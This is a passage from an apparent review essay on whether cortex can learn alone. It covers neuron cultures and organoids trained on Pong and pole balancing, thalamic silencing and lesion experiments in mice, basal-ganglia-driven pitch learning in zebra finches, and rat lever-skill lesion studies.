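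### Neurons trained on games

Games add the missing distinction between responses that succeed and responses that fail. The best-known experiment, *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022), connected cultures of cortical neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong. The neurons came from either mouse embryos or human stem cells, and each culture grew as a thin layer on a chip covered with electrodes. Eight electrodes signalled the position of the ball, and the neurons' activity elsewhere on the chip moved the paddle up or down.

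The feedback was based on the free energy principle, a theory that living systems act to make their inputs less surprising. When the paddle missed the ball, the computer stimulated the culture unpredictably for four seconds. When it hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same brief, regular signal. If the theory is right, the neurons should reorganize their activity in ways that reduce misses.

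Sessions lasted 20 minutes, and the researchers compared the first 5 minutes with the remaining 15. Rallies became longer in both the mouse cultures (101 sessions with 9 cultures) and the human ones (138 sessions with 11). They didn't become longer in any of the controls, which were chips without cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, and a simulated paddle driven by random noise. The increases were statistically clear (t = 6.15 for mouse cultures and 10.44 for human ones), but the tests counted each session separately, although many came from the same few cultures. The human cultures also started worse than the empty chips, so part of their improvement only brought them up to the chips' level. By the end, the human cultures beat all the controls on average rally length, but they beat only the simulated paddle on the number of rallies with more than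 three hits.

A second experiment varied the feedback over 486 sessions. Cultures with the full feedback improved during a session. Cultures that got a silent pause after each hit or miss did not improve significantly, though they still outperformed cultures whose ball kept bouncing after a miss. So the feedback affected performance, but its predictability may not be the reason. The signal for a miss was slow and long (5 pulses per second for four seconds), and the signal for a hit was fast and short (100 pulses per second for a tenth of a second). Fast stimulation can strengthen synapses by itself, which Kagan and colleagues mention as another possible explanation for their result.

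Thirty neuroscientists protested in print against the title's claim about sentience. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) objects to the claim that a single layer of neurons in a dish had displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior". Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had used "sentience" in a technical sense, defined in the original paper as "responsive to sensory impressions", but conceded that they had left out some relevant earlier work. Other groups had connected cultures to simulated bodies long before. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* describes one culture that learned to keep a simulated aircraft level.

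The difficulty of the task matters more to the question of the cortical algorithm than the choice of words does. *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?*, a blog post, points out that a programmer could write the winning strategy as a single conditional statement: if an electrode that means "the ball is above you" is active, the paddle goes up. The ball also seems to move more slowly than the paddle, so this rule might be enough for perfect play.

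To make the mouse cultures, the researchers separated cortical tissue into individual cells, which destroyed its layers and long-range connections. The cells grew new connections in the dish but did not re-form the circuit that Mountcastle and his successors describe. Learning Pong in such a culture is therefore evidence about what cortical neurons can do in almost any arrangement. If a culture failed at a harder game, that would not be evidence that the intact circuit would fail too.

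Organoids, small balls of tissue that grow from stem cells and partly organize themselves, keep somewhat more structure. In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues trained mouse organoids to balance a virtual pole by moving the cart beneath it, a standard exercise for learning algorithms. According to Science News' *Clumps of mouse brain cells can learn to play a virtual game*, trained organoids kept the pole up for at least 20 seconds nearly half the time, compared with less than 5 per cent of the time for organoids that got random training signals or none.

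The random signals are a good control because they show that stimulation alone doesn't produce the improvement. But the results varied more than the headline figure indicates. The University of California's *Organoid Training System and Methods* reports a success rate above 45 per cent for continuous training but about 23 per cent for training in cycles, and it claims an advantage over the controls for most organoids.

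In the pole experiment, the feedback also contributed more to the learning than it did in Pong. A reinforcement-learning program, which learns from success and failure which choices work, chose which neurons received the training signal. UC Santa Cruz (2026) quotes Robbins comparing the program to an "artificial coach" that tells the organoid to change a little in a particular way. A hit-or-miss signal carries at most one bit of information each time. If a program instead picked two neurons out of ten, it would have 45 possible pairs, so its choice could carry about 5.5 bits, and it would choose using what it had learned from earlier attempts.

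In the slice experiment, the equipment only supplied input. In Pong, it also scored each result. In the pole task, it did part of the credit assignment, which many researchers would attribute to the basal ganglia and dopamine in a living brain. The computer did the most in the tasks that look most like intelligent behaviour, so those tasks are weak evidence that cortex can learn such things alone. They do offer an engineer some encouragement. A general-purpose program was good enough to train the tissue on the pole task, so for a task this small the tissue evidently didn't need a faithful copy of a striatum.

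Neither system's improvement lasted long. The organoids played for 15 minutes, rested for 45 and then needed retraining. The Pong cultures also seemed to start afresh in each session, but the slices still showed their trained interval one to six hours after training. Some of the improvement in the games may therefore come from brief changes in the neurons' excitability rather than from plasticity.

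David Haussler, a co-author of the organoid study, told Science News that long-term memory probably requires more complex signals, such as dopamine, that organoids lack. That is plausible, but the tissue might also forget because it is immature. Human cultures that Kagan's group grew by one method took 73 days to show the synchronized bursts that mouse cultures showed after 14, so age in the dish makes a large difference. Giving an organoid a pulse of dopamine after each success and testing it again the next day could help distinguish these explanations.

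*Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior*, an earlier paper on cultures that control robots and simulated animals, describes a culture's lack of attention and drives as an advantage, because these could confuse the results. That is reasonable for studying how networks compute, but when the question is whether the cortex can learn alone, this lack makes a failure to learn hard to interpret, since an animal with no drives might not learn much either.

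### Adding thalamic tissue

Researchers can also add a missing structure to isolated cortex. They grow a thalamic organoid and a cortical organoid separately, then fuse them into an assembloid, in which each part sends fibres into the other. *Protocol for generating human assembloids to investigate thalamocortical and corticothalamic synaptic transmission* (Nityanandam, Patton and colleagues, 2025) describes how to make these assembloids from human stem cells and record from single neurons in them.

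*Synaptic plasticity in human thalamocortical assembloids* found that stimulating such tissue could produce lasting strengthening and lasting weakening of synapses, both from thalamus to cortex and from cortex to thalamus. The mechanisms differed from those in rodents. A model that treats the connections with the thalamus as fixed would therefore leave out synapses that can learn. The experiment doesn't show that cortical learning requires those synapses, because cortical slices without a thalamus also learn.

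The thalamus has a clearer effect on how the cortex develops. Nishimura and colleagues at Nagoya University reported in 2025 that signals between the two tissues drive the development of particular cortical cell types. *Spatially defined axonal guidance in neural organoids with micropatterned microfluidic channels* cites a related finding that fibres from the thalamic part led to a greater variety of cortical cells and a larger share of neurons typical of the upper layers. The paper presents this as support for the protocortex hypothesis, the idea that the cortex starts out much the same everywhere and that incoming fibres make its areas different. The cortex also affects the thalamus. According to *Electrophysiological Properties of Human Cortical Organoids*, thalamic neurons fired more often after fusion with a cortical organoid.

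Needing the thalamus during development is different from all three kinds of dependence in the cup-recognizing network. If the thalamus only helps to produce the right mixture of cells, an engineer could specify the finished mixture without reproducing how it developed. But the same finding also weakens any negative conclusion from cortical organoids. An organoid grown without a thalamus may have the wrong mixture of cells, so it might learn badly even if normal adult cortex could learn the same task alone.

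The Transmitter's *Assembloids illuminate circuit-level changes linked to autism, neurodevelopment* shows signals travelling through an assembloid, a set of fused organoids, that models the circuit from cortex through striatum and thalamus back to cortex. Training this assembloid on the pole task would be a more direct test than the anatomy or the games have provided so far. The controls would be organoids of cortex alone and of cortex fused with more cortex, in case extra tissue of any kind helps. If the full circuit learned from a plain signal of success or failure, while the cortical organoids still needed a program to choose which neurons to stimulate, the added structures would be doing some of the credit assignment that the program does now.

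## Experiments that silence or damage the thalamus

Cutting a piece of cortex free removes all its outside connections at the same time. To find out what the thalamus contributes, experimenters switch off only the thalamus, either temporarily or permanently.

To silence the thalamus briefly, experimenters put a light-sensitive protein into inhibitory neurons, often those of the thalamic reticular nucleus, which forms a shell around the thalamus. Light makes these neurons fire, and within a few milliseconds they silence the thalamic cells they contact. An experimenter can therefore disrupt one part of a task without disrupting the rest. To damage the thalamus permanently, experimenters can use a modified virus that kills the cells of a chosen nucleus.

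### How long visual activity lasts without the thalamus

Reinhold, in *Cortical Dynamics in Visual Processing*, silenced the visual thalamus of mice while they looked at a pattern of stripes. The stripes stayed on the screen, but activity in the primary visual cortex decayed with a time constant of about 10 milliseconds, which means it fell to 37 per cent of its initial level after 10 milliseconds and to about 5 per cent after 30.

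This is surprisingly fast, because cortical neurons also excite each other. About 45 milliseconds after the stripes appeared, they were already supplying more of the excitation than the thalamus was. In the simplest model of such a circuit, feedback makes activity last longer:

T = τ / (1 − w)

Here τ is the time over which a single neuron's response fades, w is the share of the circuit's activity that it feeds back to itself, and T is the time over which the whole circuit's activity fades. *Stabilized Supralinear Network Model of Responses to Surround Stimuli* gives normal values of T in primates as roughly 65 milliseconds in primary sensory areas and 200 to 350 in motor and frontal areas. If τ is 10 milliseconds, w must be about 0.85 in the sensory areas and 0.95 to 0.97 in the motor and frontal areas. A T of 10 milliseconds implies a w close to zero.

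Inhibition probably explains much of the difference. Cortical neurons inhibit as well as excite each other, and w is the excitation that remains after inhibition cancels part of it. When Reinhold weakened inhibition in visual cortex, cortical activity lasted longer after the thalamus went silent. The measurement may also underestimate how strong the feedback was before the light came on. A neuron that drops below its firing threshold stops sending signals, so removing a strong input can switch off the feedback too.

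The visual cortex's dependence on the thalamus for input is enough to explain this result. Silencing the visual thalamus is a little like shutting the eyes, and a camera that stimulated the same fibres might work as well as the thalamus. Silencing the thalamus left the spontaneous activity of the visual cortex unchanged in anaesthetized mice, but reduced it in awake mice. *Local and thalamic origins of correlated ongoing and sensory-evoked cortical activities* describes the reverse experiment, in which researchers silenced the firing of the touch cortex and measured the remaining thalamic input. They concluded that the fluctuations shared by neighbouring neurons come from inside the cortex. So the cortex can generate activity by itself, as isolated slabs do, but in the visual cortex this activity doesn't preserve an image.

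### Holding a plan for a second

Frontal cortex is a better test, because it has to keep information after the stimulus is gone. Guo, Inagaki and colleagues (2017), in *Maintenance of persistent activity in a frontal thalamocortical loop*, trained mice to feel with their whiskers where a pole stood. The pole then moved away, and the mouse had to wait a little over a second for a tone before licking left or right. It got water if it chose the correct side. During the wait, many neurons in a frontal area called the anterior lateral motor cortex fire at different rates depending on which way the mouse is about to lick.

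The researchers silenced the parts of the thalamus that exchange signals with this area, mainly the ventral medial and ventral anterior-lateral nuclei. Strong light cut thalamic activity to 2 per cent of normal. Between 20 and 120 milliseconds after the light came on, the frontal neurons fired at 6 per cent of their normal rate, and 309 of 314 slowed. The cortex began to fall silent about 5 milliseconds after the thalamus did. This delay is long enough for a direct signal, but a detour through the primary motor cortex would have taken more than 14 milliseconds.

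Silencing other parts of the cortex had much less effect. The voltage inside the frontal neurons fell by 18.7 millivolts without the thalamus, 3.3 without the primary motor cortex and 1.4 without the matching area in the other hemisphere. Yet the light had silenced at least 38,062 neurons that project from the other hemisphere, compared with at least 16,558 in the thalamus. Dividing each voltage change by the number of neurons makes a thalamic neuron about 30 times as influential:

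(18.7 / 16,558) / (1.4 / 38,062) ≈ 31

The figure is rough, because both counts are minimums and the effects of many neurons don't simply add up.

The thalamus also depends on the frontal cortex. When Guo and colleagues silenced the frontal area, activity in the connected thalamic nuclei fell to 25 per cent of normal. It seems that neither structure can hold the plan alone, and that the activity persists by circulating between them. Milder silencing of the thalamus on one side, which left about two thirds of its activity, still made the mice choose wrongly more often when they had to lick towards the opposite side. *The direct and indirect pathways of the basal ganglia* cites a similar task in which activating and deactivating the thalamus on one side pushed the choice in opposite directions, which a general disturbance of the brain would be unlikely to do.

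### Does the thalamus supply a pattern or only excitation?

The thalamus may only have been supplying steady excitation, even though a collapse this complete looks like operating dependence. Suppose that a frontal area contains a "left" group and a "right" group of neurons, and that each neuron fires only if it gets more than 10 units of input. Each neuron in an active group gets 8 units from its own group, and every neuron gets 5 units from the thalamus. When the mouse is planning to lick left, each neuron in the left group gets 8 + 5 = 13 units and keeps firing, while each neuron in the right group gets 5 and stays silent.

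Without the thalamus, the left group gets only 8 units and stops, so the plan is lost. In this invented case, the thalamus never carried information about left or right, and a constant current from an electrode could have replaced it. Switching the thalamus back on wouldn't restore the plan, because both groups would then get 5 units.

Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with light 20 times weaker to look for a more specific contribution from the thalamus. Of the 83 neurons whose firing rate changed, 32 fired faster, whereas all 83 should have slowed down if the thalamus simply added the same amount to each neuron's rate. The difference between a neuron's activity on left and right trials also shrank by about a third on average, including in some neurons whose overall rate stayed the same.

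These results rule out the simplest kind of uniform support, but not every kind. In the researchers' computer models, linear circuits, in which a neuron's output is proportional to its input, failed to reproduce the data. Circuits with more realistic neurons could reproduce it whether the thalamic fibres were specific to left and right or acted on all neurons alike. The invented circuit above belongs to this second type. Guo and colleagues write that distinguishing the two possibilities will require controlling thalamic neurons according to the direction they prefer.

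In the two main nuclei, 69 per cent of the recorded thalamic neurons distinguished left trials from right ones, almost the same share as in the frontal cortex. But the few thalamic neurons that kept firing normally after the cortex fell silent were poor at distinguishing them, which suggests that the thalamus gets information about direction from the cortex.

*Mechanisms of distributed working memory in a large-scale network of macaque neocortex* offers a purely cortical alternative. It notes that nobody has conclusively shown that an isolated cortical area can sustain this kind of memory activity. In its proposed model, each area is too weakly connected internally to hold a memory alone, but many areas hold it together through long-range cortical fibres. The cortex as a whole could then still be self-sufficient. The mouse experiment counts against this explanation for the licking task, since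 silencing either of two cortical partners barely affected the frontal area. But the researchers silenced them one at a time, and losing several at once might have a larger effect.

### Reaching for food

Movement poses a similar problem over a longer sequence. When a mouse picks up food, its motor cortex has to produce a series of activity patterns as the paw lifts, opens and closes. Many researchers thought that the cortex does this largely by itself once something has put it into the right starting state. Their main evidence came from monkeys. Churchland and colleagues (2012) recorded from motor cortex during reaches and could predict much of its future activity from its past activity alone, according to *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*.

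This isn't as strong as it sounds. Write x for the state of the motor cortex, u for its input from outside, and f for the rule that produces the next state:

x_next = f(x, u)

Because the cortex and thalamus are connected in loops, the thalamus's input to the cortex may depend largely on the cortex's own activity. Someone who records only from the cortex could then predict its next activity from its current activity, and wrongly conclude that the cortex needs no input.

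Sauerbrei, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical pattern generation during dexterous movement is input-driven*, got around this by controlling the cortex's state, x. They used light to force the motor cortex of mice into an abnormal state just as the mice were about to reach, which stopped them from starting, and then switched off the light. If the cortex could produce the reach by itself, it should have needed to return to its usual starting state first. On some trials it produced the normal reaching pattern immediately, without passing through that state, and on others it never produced the pattern. If the cortex started from much the same state each time, the difference probably came from its input, u.

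The researchers also recorded from the thalamus and motor cortex at the same time, and found that changes in cortical activity depended on both thalamic activity and the current state of the cortex. They concluded that the circuit that generates a reach spans several brain regions. This is good evidence against the idea that the cortex needs only an initial input to generate a movement.

The kind of dependence is harder to determine. According to Medical Xpress (2019), the thalamic input could include the position of the arm, visual information, commands from other brain regions and predictions about the coming movement. If the essential input is the arm's position, a robot's joint sensors could supply it, and the cortex would have only an input dependence. A prediction from the cerebellum would be much harder to replace. Adam Hantman, who led the work, planned to switch separate parts of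 the thalamus on and off to learn which inputs drive the movement.

### Keeping and changing a rule

The motor nuclei of the thalamus receive signals from the basal ganglia and cerebellum as well as the cortex, so silencing them removes several contributions at once. Experiments on the mediodorsal nucleus, which has dense connections to and from the prefrontal cortex, show more clearly what the thalamus may add. Much of this evidence comes from Michael Halassa's laboratory, and this account follows his own summary, *A Decade of Thalamus* (Halassa, 2025). *A Decade of Thalamus* describes a task in which a cue tells a mouse whether to attend to a light or a sound. After a delay, both appear together and often point to different places, so the mouse has to remember which one to follow. Switching off the prefrontal cortex during the cue or the delay reduces performance to chance, but switching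 it off when the light and sound appear makes no difference.

Schmitt and colleagues (2017) recorded from the prefrontal cortex and the mediodorsal nucleus during this task. A different sequence of prefrontal neurons fired for each rule. A typical mediodorsal neuron responded similarly whichever rule applied, so its activity could not have specified the rule for the cortex. When they silenced the mediodorsal nucleus, prefrontal neurons still responded to the cue but no longer formed the stable sequences that held the rule. Halassa proposes that mediodorsal input strengthens the effect prefrontal neurons have on each other, which lets the cortex sustain a pattern it has produced itself.

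This resembles the invented example with the left and right groups, where the thalamus provides support and the cortex provides the content. Other laboratories have found similar effects. *Central Thalamic-Medial Prefrontal Control of Adaptive Responding in the Rat* describes how Bolkan and colleagues studied mice that had to remember which way they had turned in a T-shaped maze. Inhibiting the mediodorsal nucleus impaired performance more when the mice had to remember for longer. Fibres from this nucleus to the prefrontal cortex helped neurons there keep firing during the delay, while fibres from the prefrontal cortex back to the nucleus mattered later, when the mouse made its choice.

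Two studies suggest that the mediodorsal nucleus adjusts prefrontal activity to the situation rather than only supplying constant support. Rikhye and colleagues (2018) taught mice two sets of cues and switched between the sets. Individual mediodorsal neurons signaled which set was in use, but not the cue or the rule. One group of these neurons sustained the prefrontal patterns that suited the current set. Another suppressed the patterns that belonged to the old set, and mice could not switch when the researchers suppressed this second group. In 2021, Mukherjee and colleagues found that two such groups differ in the genes they express and in their wiring. One boosts prefrontal activity when there is little evidence to go on, and the other increases inhibition when the evidence conflicts.

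A constant current couldn't replace a signal like this, because the signal has to change with the situation. An experimenter who knows which set of cues is in use could provide the signal by hand, but outside the laboratory something has to work out the context from what is happening. Halassa thinks the thalamus does this by compressing the activity of many prefrontal neurons into a few signals about context. If that is right, the prefrontal cortex depends on the thalamus for its operation, and an engineer would then need to rebuild this compression, though perhaps not the thalamus's circuitry.

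Lam and colleagues (2025) studied a harder version of the problem in tree shrews, small mammals whose prefrontal cortex is more like a primate's than a mouse's is. The cues were sometimes ambiguous, and the rule sometimes reversed without warning. After an error, the animal had to judge whether it had misread the cue and should keep the rule, or whether the rule had changed. Different groups of mediodorsal neurons tracked uncertainty about the cue and uncertainty about the rule, and the thalamus separated the two more clearly than the prefrontal cortex did. The neurons that tracked uncertainty about the rule became more active when an error probably meant that the rule had changed.

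Halassa calls this a credit assignment problem, and it is one in the sense that the animal has to find the cause of its mistake. But deciding whether to blame a cue or a rule is much simpler than deciding which of billions of synapses to adjust, and the mediodorsal nucleus could help with the first without taking part in the second. A signal that the rule has changed would still help a learning system decide when to learn something new and when to ignore an error.

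The human evidence fits this picture but can't test it. Bin Wang, Burkhard Pleger and colleagues (2025) scanned volunteers who were learning by trial and error which response to give, while the correct responses occasionally reversed. Some people mostly repeated responses that had succeeded before, and others relied more on a mental model of how the task worked. Halassa reports that activity in the mediodorsal thalamus varied with the strategy people were using. Brain scans show which regions are active together, but not whether the thalamus helped set the strategy or only reflected a choice made in the cortex.

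In *Progressive Changes Between Thalamic Nuclei and Cortical Networks Across Stimulus–Response Learning*, Jarrett, Zwosta and colleagues (2025) analysed scans of 52 people who practised eight associations between pictures and key presses, with 98 trials for each picture. As the responses became more automatic, activity in the higher-order thalamus became less closely linked to activity in a frontal and parietal network that helps to control behaviour. Activity in the left mediodorsal nuclei became more closely linked to another cortical network, while activity in the right ones became less closely linked to it, which no simple theory of the thalamus would predict.

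### Learning to aim

All the silencing experiments so far used animals that had already learned their task. In *Dissociable roles of distinct thalamic circuits in learning reaches to spatial targets*, Sibener, Mosberger and colleagues (2025) examined the learning itself. A mouse with its head held still moved a joystick with its right paw and got a reward if the joystick entered an invisible target area. Once the mouse could do this reliably, or after 53 days, the researchers moved the target to a new direction.

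One study compared two thalamic nuclei that project to different places. The parafascicular nucleus sends the striatum almost as many connections as the motor cortex does. The ventroanterior/ventrolateral nucleus, or VAL, projects to the motor cortex and not to the striatum. Microscope recordings from ten mice training on a reaching task showed that both nuclei were most active during the reaches. A computer program could work out the direction of a reach from parafascicular activity much better early in training than later. VAL activity was less informative about direction.

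The researchers then destroyed either the parafascicular nucleus or VAL on both sides of the brain before training. The eight mice without a working parafascicular nucleus tried as often as the ten control mice and moved at normal speed, but they hit the target much less often and never learned to aim consistently. The seven mice with VAL lesions learned the direction as well as their controls. They moved faster and overshot the target, but this didn't reduce their success.

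To learn direction, the mice needed the parafascicular nucleus, which projects heavily to the striatum, but not the nucleus that projects to the motor cortex. The important changes may therefore have taken place in the striatum, so the experiment doesn't show that learning in the cortex depends on the thalamus. It doesn't exclude this either, because the parafascicular nucleus also has connections with several cortical areas. Showing an effect on cortex would require measuring cortical synapses, some of which change only with suitable thalamic input.

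Other mice trained for 28 days before the researchers damaged either nucleus. Three weeks later, they hit the target as often as before. Together with the first experiment, this suggests that the parafascicular nucleus helps a mouse learn to aim but isn't essential once the mouse has learned. However, the aim of these mice became less consistent over nine more days of testing. The reported p-value of 0.0312 is the smallest the statistical test can produce with six animals, so all six must have changed in the same direction.

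The evidence that trained mice don't need VAL is weaker, because only four mice had that lesion. With four animals, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2⁴ = 0.125, so no change could have been statistically significant, however large the effect.

A cortical area, like the parafascicular nucleus, can be needed for learning a task but not for performing it. Pandey, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Secondary Somatosensory Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not Execution*, trained mice to find food in one of two bowls that differed only in their outer texture. The researchers gave inhibitory neurons in the secondary touch cortex an artificial receptor, so that an injected drug made these neurons fire and suppress their neighbours for several hours. Mice that got the drug half an hour before each training session did not learn to tell the textures apart, although they could still learn to tell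 ginger from cinnamon. Mice that got the drug only after becoming experts chose the correct bowl as well as before. Suppressing the area for about six hours after each training session did not impair learning.

The primary touch cortex still had its own input from the thalamus when the secondary area was suppressed, but that input evidently wasn't enough for learning. The result also shows how little one can conclude from finding that a structure is necessary for learning but not for performance. The secondary touch cortex may simply prepare information that is useful at first, such as a clearer description of each texture, and few people would infer that it contains the learning rule for the primary one. The parafascicular nucleus could likewise be supplying the striatum with the direction of the current reach, in which case learning would depend on the nucleus for input.

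### Lasting damage and sudden silence

Guo and colleagues used light to silence a part of the thalamus that includes VAL, and activity in the frontal cortex nearly stopped within a tenth of a second. Sibener and colleagues destroyed much of VAL, but their mice kept hitting targets with a joystick. The tasks might explain the different results, because Guo's mice had to hold a plan to lick for over a second, while Sibener's could move the joystick whenever they liked. The light also affected other nuclei, including the ventral medial nucleus, that the lesions may have spared. A well-practised reach might also depend less on the motor cortex than the researchers assumed.

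Another possible explanation is that the mice with lesions had three weeks to recover. Neurons that lose an input can become more excitable or respond more strongly to their remaining inputs. The cortical rhythm of the cats described earlier recovered in about a day. In the circuit with the left and right groups, the plan would survive without the thalamus if the firing threshold fell from 10 units to 7, because an active group supplies its own members with 8. The thalamus would therefore look indispensable if it were silenced suddenly but irrelevant if the circuit were tested three weeks after a lesion.

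The mice in the joystick experiment had no training during those three weeks and hit the target as often as before on their return. Nobody tested them in the first hours after the damage, so it isn't clear whether it impaired them at first. If it did, they recovered without practising the task, which would be easier to explain by a general change in excitability than by relearning the skill through another circuit.

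The drug in the touch experiment avoids some of this uncertainty. It took effect in about 20 minutes and wore off after about seven hours, so other circuits had little time to adjust, and expert mice still performed normally. This is better evidence that a structure is dispensable than normal performance after a lesion and weeks of recovery. However, the suppression was incomplete. When the researchers used the same method in the primary touch cortex, about half the neurons slowed, on average to a fifth of their normal firing rate, and some of the others did not change. The remaining activity might have been enough for a trained mouse to perform the task.

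An experiment could separate these explanations by silencing the same thalamic nucleus for a second, a day and a month in mice that have learned the same task, while testing them throughout. If activity in the frontal cortex collapsed at first but the cortex could hold a plan again after a few days without practice, the thalamus had probably been supplying excitation that the cortex could learn to do without. If the mice could hold a plan again only after retraining, another circuit had probably taken over the thalamus's role. A deficit that lasted even when an electrode supplied steady excitation would be much better evidence that the thalamus computes something the cortex can't.

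## Basal ganglia lesions and recordings during skill learning

The joystick experiment on the parafascicular nucleus suggests that practice may change connections in the striatum, but it doesn't show how those changes relate to any in the cortex. The basal ganglia might learn a skill first and then train the cortex to perform it, meaning that their signals determine how connections in the cortex change. Or the cortex might train the basal ganglia in the same way. The cortex would depend on the basal ganglia for learning only if they train it.

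### How songbirds correct their pitch

The clearest evidence that a basal ganglia circuit can train another circuit comes from zebra finches. A young male learns to copy an adult tutor's song. His attempts vary a great deal at first, then settle into a stable copy over thousands of repetitions. Birds have no six-layered neocortex, but parts of their forebrain do similar work, and two pathways there control song. The motor pathway runs from a region called HVC to one called RA, then to the neurons that control the vocal muscles. The second pathway runs from HVC through Area X, the songbird's counterpart of the basal ganglia, then through the thalamus to a region called LMAN, which projects to RA.

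Young finches need a basal ganglia pathway to learn their song, though adults can sing theirs without it. One reason is that the pathway makes the song vary, and a bird needs that variation to discover better notes by trial and error. In *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit*, Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee (2005) used drugs to inactivate LMAN, the pathway's output nucleus, in young birds. The birds' songs quickly became much more uniform, and the variation returned when the drugs wore off.

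Andalman and Fee (2009), in *A basal ganglia-forebrain circuit in the songbird biases motor output to avoid vocal errors*, tested whether the pathway also pushes the song in a useful direction. A computer measured the pitch of one syllable as each bird sang it and played noise within 4 milliseconds whenever the pitch was above a threshold. The birds gradually lowered the pitch, and when the researchers reversed the rule, the birds raised it. Each morning the researchers moved the threshold to the bird's new average pitch, so the bird had to keep changing its pitch to avoid the noise. The pitch changed by an average of 15.5 hertz (cycles per second) a day.

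On alternate days, after about four hours of singing, the researchers blocked LMAN with a nerve toxin. The syllable's pitch immediately moved back by an average of 16.3 hertz, close to where it had been that morning, which suggests that practice had not yet changed the motor pathway. The shift exposed the bird to more noise 30 of 34 times. Infusing the same liquid without the toxin had no significant effect.

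Blocking LMAN therefore makes it possible to split the pitch P into two parts:

P = M + B

M is the pitch that the motor pathway produces while LMAN is blocked, and B is the bias that depends on LMAN. Suppose a bird starts at 600 hertz and lowers the syllable by 15 hertz a day. On the first afternoon, M is still 600 and B is −15, so he sings at 585. By the next afternoon, M has fallen to 585 and B is again −15, so he sings at 570. On the tenth afternoon he sings at 450 hertz. Blocking LMAN then returns him to 465 hertz, not 600, because the motor pathway now produces all of the correction except the latest day's.

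The real birds behaved much like this. The bias, B, was about as large as the change in pitch the bird had learned that morning, however far the pitch had moved on previous days. About a day later, the motor pathway's contribution, M, changed by almost the same number of hertz. After the researchers controlled for whether training pushed the pitch up or down, the previous day's bias accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in how much M changed, compared with 18 per cent for the same day's bias.

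The simple rule that strengthens synapses between jointly active neurons could copy the correction into the motor pathway. While LMAN activates certain RA neurons to lower the pitch, the HVC neurons for that moment of the song are also active, so the connections from HVC to those RA neurons would grow stronger. After enough repetitions, HVC could produce the lower pitch without LMAN. The motor pathway would not need a way to determine which change in pitch had avoided the noise, because the basal ganglia pathway would already have done that credit assignment. Andalman and Fee consider a rule of this kind, but also suggest that the copying might happen during sleep. The birds' pitch tended to move about 6 hertz further in the trained direction overnight.

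If this account is right, the motor pathway depends on the basal ganglia to learn. The signal it receives is much more specific than a reward prediction error, since it has to change the activity of particular neurons in a particular direction at one point in the song. The weak part of the case is the link between the bias and the lasting change. Learning stopped while LMAN was blocked, and earlier studies had found that lesions of the basal ganglia pathway prevent changes in song, but the match between B and later changes in M is only a correlation. Andalman and Fee accept that separate mechanisms could produce the two. HVC might also generate the correction itself and need LMAN's input only for the correction to take effect.

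There is better evidence that Area X takes part. *Sensory substitution reveals a manipulation bias* describes deaf finches that learned to change their pitch in response to a substitute for the sound they could no longer hear. None of the five birds with lesions in Area X changed pitch more than deaf controls did. One bird whose lesion missed its target did change its pitch, which suggests that the surgery itself didn't prevent learning.

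### A lever skill that survives without motor cortex

Bence Ölveczky, one of the songbird researchers, later studied how the motor cortex changes with learning. Like most neuroscientists, he assumed that learned movements originate there (Harvard Gazette, *Creatures of habit*, 2015). Kawai, Markman and colleagues found that rats could perform a learned skill without the motor cortex, although they needed it to learn the skill (*Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill*, 2015). The rats had to press a lever twice, 0.7 seconds apart, to get water. Over about a month of training, each rat developed its own routine of movements to fill the time between presses.

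When the researchers destroyed the motor cortex of trained rats, the routines were unchanged on the first day back, before the rats could have relearned them through practice. Rats that lost the motor cortex before training never developed such routines. Olveczky (2015) plots how many rats learned the task, out of 15 with an intact motor cortex and 11 without.

The striatum had a different role. *The basal ganglia control the detailed kinematics of learned motor skills* (2021) reports that its sensorimotor part, which receives most of its input from the movement and touch areas of cortex and from the thalamus, is crucial for producing the detailed movements. Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum during motor*, then disabled the inputs to this region separately. They used viruses to put a toxin into only those neurons that project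 to it, which stopped the neurons from releasing their chemical signals. Together, the experiments gave these results:

| Disabled part | Disabled before training | Disabled after training |
|---|---|---|
| Motor cortex | Rats did not learn the skill | Skill intact |
| Sensorimotor striatum | Rats did not learn the skill | Skill lost |
| Motor cortex neurons that project to the sensorimotor striatum | Rats did not learn the skill | Skill intact |
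| Thalamic neurons that project to the sensorimotor striatum | Not tested | Skill lost and not relearned |
| Touch cortex | Normal learning | Not tested |

Control rats met the researchers' standard for learning after about 18,600 attempts on average. None of the rats with silenced motor cortex neurons met it within 30,000 attempts, and some still hadn't after 60,000, even though the virus reached only about half of the intended neurons in the infected areas.

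To find where the brain stores the skill, Wolff and colleagues also injected trained rats with ZIP, a drug that reverses the strengthening of synapses. Injections into the sensorimotor striatum reduced performance to roughly the level of beginners. The rats then relearned the task in about 24,700 attempts, so the drug hadn't permanently damaged the circuit. Injections into the motor cortex caused only the brief dip that also follows sham surgery or a break in training. At least part of the memory therefore seems to be in the striatum. Since the thalamic input is also necessary, Wolff and colleagues suggest that the motor cortex guides changes in the synapses between thalamus and striatum and is no longer needed once those changes are complete.

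The exact location is less certain than the table suggests. Researchers don't know exactly how ZIP works. The silenced motor cortex neurons also branch to the thalamus and spinal cord, and the silenced thalamic neurons also branch to the cortex, so the loss of those connections may have contributed to the effects.

The thalamic result also seems to conflict with the joystick experiment, in which mice that lost the parafascicular nucleus after training hit the target as often as before. This may be because Sibener and colleagues trained mice to aim a movement they could already make, while the lever task required a new sequence. After Wolff and colleagues silenced the thalamic neurons, their rats could still press the lever, but they moved much like one another and like beginners. Wolff and colleagues also silenced neurons in neighbouring thalamic nuclei, which may have been intact in the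 mice. Longer recovery is probably not the reason, because Wolff's rats failed to recover even with extensive retraining.

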